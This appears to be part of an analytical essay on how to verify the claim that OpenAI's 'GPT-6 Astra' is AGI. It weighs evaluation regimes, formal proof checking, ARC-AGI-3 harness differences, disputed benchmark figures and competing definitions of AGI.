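Government institutes have a similar problem when the company reports their findings. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took part in a US government review that Altman called a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Brockman told reporters that the government had come back with nothing to change. The review is voluntary, and its framework expressly disclaims preclearance (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Taking part therefore doesn't amount to official permission to release Astra, much less a finding that it is AGI.

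In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Someone working inside a company might notice a change in capability months before an announcement, which the Microsoft panel could not have done. METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ended on 29 October, is the best available preview of this arrangement, although it began a month before the pledge. It suggests that companies can promise evaluators access more easily than they can promise publication. Embedded evaluators should have a written right to publish at least their conclusion and any disagreement with the company, even if the evidence stays secret.

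The White House accord of 29 September provides for internal controls and an external auditor at the six companies that signed it, but no law enforces it. An auditor may confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without checking whether the tests measure anything useful. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report how much they used third-party evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Such laws mainly give outsiders more documents to read, and they penalise false statements more readily than poor tests.

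The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But as Constantin points out, it can evaluate a model only once the model is on the market, so a system that a company keeps for internal use may escape evaluation. The Commission can use these powers only to check compliance or investigate serious risks, so it would have little reason to determine whether a harmless system counts as AGI.

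The best available way to check a disputed claim is probably to combine checkers. A benchmark owner could supply private tasks, METR or an institute could read the internal records, and both could register their plans before either saw a result. Any disagreement between them would also be worth publishing.

### When the check doesn't depend on the checker

In mathematics, a proof can be verified so rigorously that it hardly matters who checks it. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can run the same check, so the author's motives and reputation are irrelevant. Even if the proof is long and unreadable, readers need to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

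Formal checking can resolve doubts that referees leave open, but it used to take a lot of work. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales started a project to check the whole proof formally, and his team finished in 2014. AI systems can now write many formal proofs, so this kind of check takes people much less work.

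A proof assistant's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a formally verified proof for Erdős Problem 124, but mathematicians soon pointed out that it had solved an easier version of the problem. A person who knows the subject still has to read the statement, though this takes far less time than checking the proof.

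A formal proof confirms the result but doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. A proof checker would accept the same file whether a model wrote it from the bare question, a mathematician supplied the main idea, or the model copied an old paper. Crediting the model with the ability to do research therefore also requires the prompts and logs. A stronger test is to give fresh copies of the model only the problem statement, with no web access, and count how many succeed. If 2 out of 50 do, the proof is just as certain, but the claim about the model should state a 4% success rate.

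Few other capabilities have such a checker. A program can confirm that an agent has retrieved a secret file from a test network, but people have to judge whether a legal brief is persuasive or a business plan is sound. They will still need the slower procedure for most of the work that definitions of AGI cover.

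## Applying the procedure to the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI has to go through the slower procedure because no proof checker can settle it. The first step is to specify the system and the criterion, but the people who made the claim never wrote a criterion down.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch briefing on 3 September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and thought "it might be about this model". Constantin reports that he left readers to decide for themselves, but added, "I think we're there." He was vaguer before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman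 About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. This financial interest is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Huang had also declared AGI in March, when his test was whether an AI could create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post didn't mention that test. An analyst told her that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this was hypothetical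 until somebody saw it happen.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web assumes that Brockman meant OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but an evaluator would still have to ask, as Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did, which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. The claim doesn't reach level 1 of the seven-level ladder in the previous section, because that level requires a written criterion. Evaluators can therefore test Astra only against criteria that other people have written.

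### The evidence so far

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. The table below combines that comparison with scores from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and with independent results from ARC Prize and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

| Ability | Evidence about Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|
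| Learning unfamiliar tasks | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Independently tested |
| Work from 44 occupations | Below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA | Independently tested |
| Long tasks on a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Reported by the developer |
| Research-level mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Reported by the developer |
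| Difficult academic questions | 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Reported by the developer |
| Passing for a person in conversation | Results from earlier GPT models | Inferred from earlier models |
| Creating something its designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models | Inferred from earlier models |
| Physical tasks, such as making coffee in a strange kitchen | None | Not tested |
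| The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | None for the full set | Not tested |

It is reasonable to expect Astra to hold a conversation at least as well as older GPT models. This inference is weaker evidence than a test of Astra itself, though, because new models can be worse than older ones at some tasks. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

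OpenAI also changed some of its reported scores after publishing them. Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it made things up in an internal test) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Some of the changes also helped Anthropic's models. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't work out whether 4.2% and 2% differ by more than chance.

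Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still under independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote its assessment on 10 September. Even if mathematicians accept it, the result doesn't belong in the table, because a more capable internal model produced the proof. OpenAI used Astra afterwards to formalise and verify it, which is some evidence that Astra can write formal proofs.

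### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar, turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra on a partly private set of games with two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results and the cost of each run.

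| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

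With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward any notes it writes, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which condenses earlier material so that the model can keep using it.

Saved reasoning may not explain the whole gap. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to save, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of that gain, but ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of the two features.

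Before the launch, OpenAI had argued for the second harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products keep it too. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

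François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguished general settings available to every API customer, which he considers fair, from harnesses built for the benchmark. An earlier test reported by The Decoder supports the concern about custom harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Next Web points out that the Provider Adapter uses documented features any developer can call, although Live Science described it as inaccessible to rival developers. Neither feature gives Astra any knowledge of the games.

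ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes comparisons fair because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The second argument is weaker, because people keep their memories between moves and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

Which score to use depends on the question. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to an employer who wants to know what the product can do, since customers can turn on the same features. Someone comparing Astra with other models needs the Standard results, which were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and noted the difference in harness in a footnote. Other models can gain from a different harness too. The Next Web reports that with a harness Nvidia built, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to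 clearing every level.

Picking the best of six runs did little to inflate the 99.9%, because the lowest Provider Adapter score was 96.7%. This selection may explain one of the discrepancies that reporters noticed. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, but the published post gave the slightly higher result at high effort.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. A player loses points for solving a game inefficiently, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the private games are about as hard, Astra beat the average tester even with the Standard harness.

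To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline excludes people who failed a level, so it is probably harder to beat than a typical participant's performance.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Its co-founder Mike Knoop also wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks.

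### Disputes over fact and disputes over definition

More testing could settle some of the disagreements about Astra. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra could test that prediction by giving it and a group of eight-year-olds the same simple tasks.

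How well Astra does ordinary work is also a question of fact, and the reported results are mixed. OpenAI reported large gains over Sol, including a rise from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks with several steps. On GDPval-AA, Astra scored about 80 Elo points below Sol, which means it would win about 39% of comparisons between the two on the usual formula (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(80/400))). It gained roughly as much on a test of longer knowledge work. The gains and the decline may both be real, since Astra could have improved at some kinds of work and got worse at others.

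Overall rankings put Astra near the front without a large lead. At launch it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and about five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place in its table of 7 September. Epoch AI's index put Astra close to the recent trend. These results are evidence against a sudden leap in general ability, but they don't show whether Astra is AGI, because several models could cross a threshold at about the same time.

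Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had used GPT-5.6 to move playlists between two music services, which took three hours of supervision, but that trial is not evidence about Astra. He also suggested watching real interest rates, which should rise by about a percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that investors expect. Rates barely moved when Astra launched. This is useful evidence about what investors expect, but they may doubt that companies will adopt AI quickly, or they may be wrong about the model.

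Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. If Walsh is right about the eight-year-old, Astra fails a definition that requires every human cognitive ability, but it could meet one that requires only the ability to do most cognitive work. Johnson thinks nobody can judge the claim until AGI has a stable definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

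The clearest disagreement over definitions is between Gary Marcus and the research company Forrester. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's reply to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to the ten tasks he had devised with Miles Brundage. Forrester objects that several of those tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and says Astra meets the first of four stages in its own August 2025 definition. That stage, "competent AGI", covers building tools, learning and collaborating with people.

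Forrester deserves credit for writing its criterion 13 months before the launch. But its general definition of AGI requires a system to pursue goals across domains, while the first stage requires only effective action within one domain under close supervision, so a system could pass that stage without being general. Forrester also concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run" and that current models collaborate unreliably. As evidence of tool-building, it cites the software libraries Astra wrote during the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize saw this in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code, so it wasn't part of the test that produced the 62.7%.

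### Verdicts under four criteria

The table below starts with the choices most favourable to Astra, which are to use the Provider Adapter result, set no minimum success rate and leave out physical tasks. Each of the last three columns changes one of these choices. "Not shown" means the question can't be decided from the published evidence. The 90% pass mark on ARC-AGI-3 is only an example, and ARC Prize doesn't use it as a criterion for AGI.

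| Criterion | Starting verdict | With the Standard harness | If it must succeed 90% of the time | If it must also do physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | Met | Not met | Met | Not shown |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Met, narrowly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Not shown | Not met | Not shown |
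| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Changing the harness affects the first two verdicts. On ARC-AGI-3, the score falls from 99.9% to 62.7%. Forrester thought Astra only just met its learning requirement, and only with the harness that improved Astra's memory, so the Standard result does not settle whether Astra meets it. If the ARC-AGI-3 pass mark were 48%, OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, Astra would pass with either harness.

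Setting a minimum success rate affects the verdict most under the charter's definition. Astra scored well below 90% on all three of OpenAI's tests of long computer tasks. People might not reach 90% on those tests either, so the verdict that Astra falls short depends on treating 90% as a fixed requirement. The charter requires only that a system outperform people. To test that, evaluators would need to give the same work to Astra and to qualified people, under the same conditions.

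If the criteria include physical tasks, both positive verdicts change to "not shown", because nobody has published a test of Astra controlling a robot. Someone who thinks AGI should include physical work can therefore say that Brockman and Huang haven't supported their claim, but not that Astra has failed.

The verdict on the Marcus–Brundage tasks stays the same because nobody has run all ten. The formalised Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to one of them, translating proofs. An easy way to start would be to run the four tasks that ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. If Astra failed three of those four, it could complete at most seven of the ten tasks, one fewer than required.

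None of the changes in the table turns "not shown" into "met". The claim is therefore "not ruled out" but not "established" under the working definition of AGI given at the start, which covers most cognitive work.

### Later results

Other models soon matched Astra's best score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five later models above 96% on ARC-AGI-3 by 17 November.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 |
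|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |

The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Its 99.95% for Astra matches the Provider Adapter result, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness, so the small differences between these models may reflect their settings as much as their abilities.

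Anyone who treats Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI should, by the same reasoning, accept that Google and Anthropic have built AGI too. Brockman might accept this, since he thought "most people's AGI threshold" would fall somewhere around this generation of models. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the leading models, but it remains useful for testing less capable ones. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.
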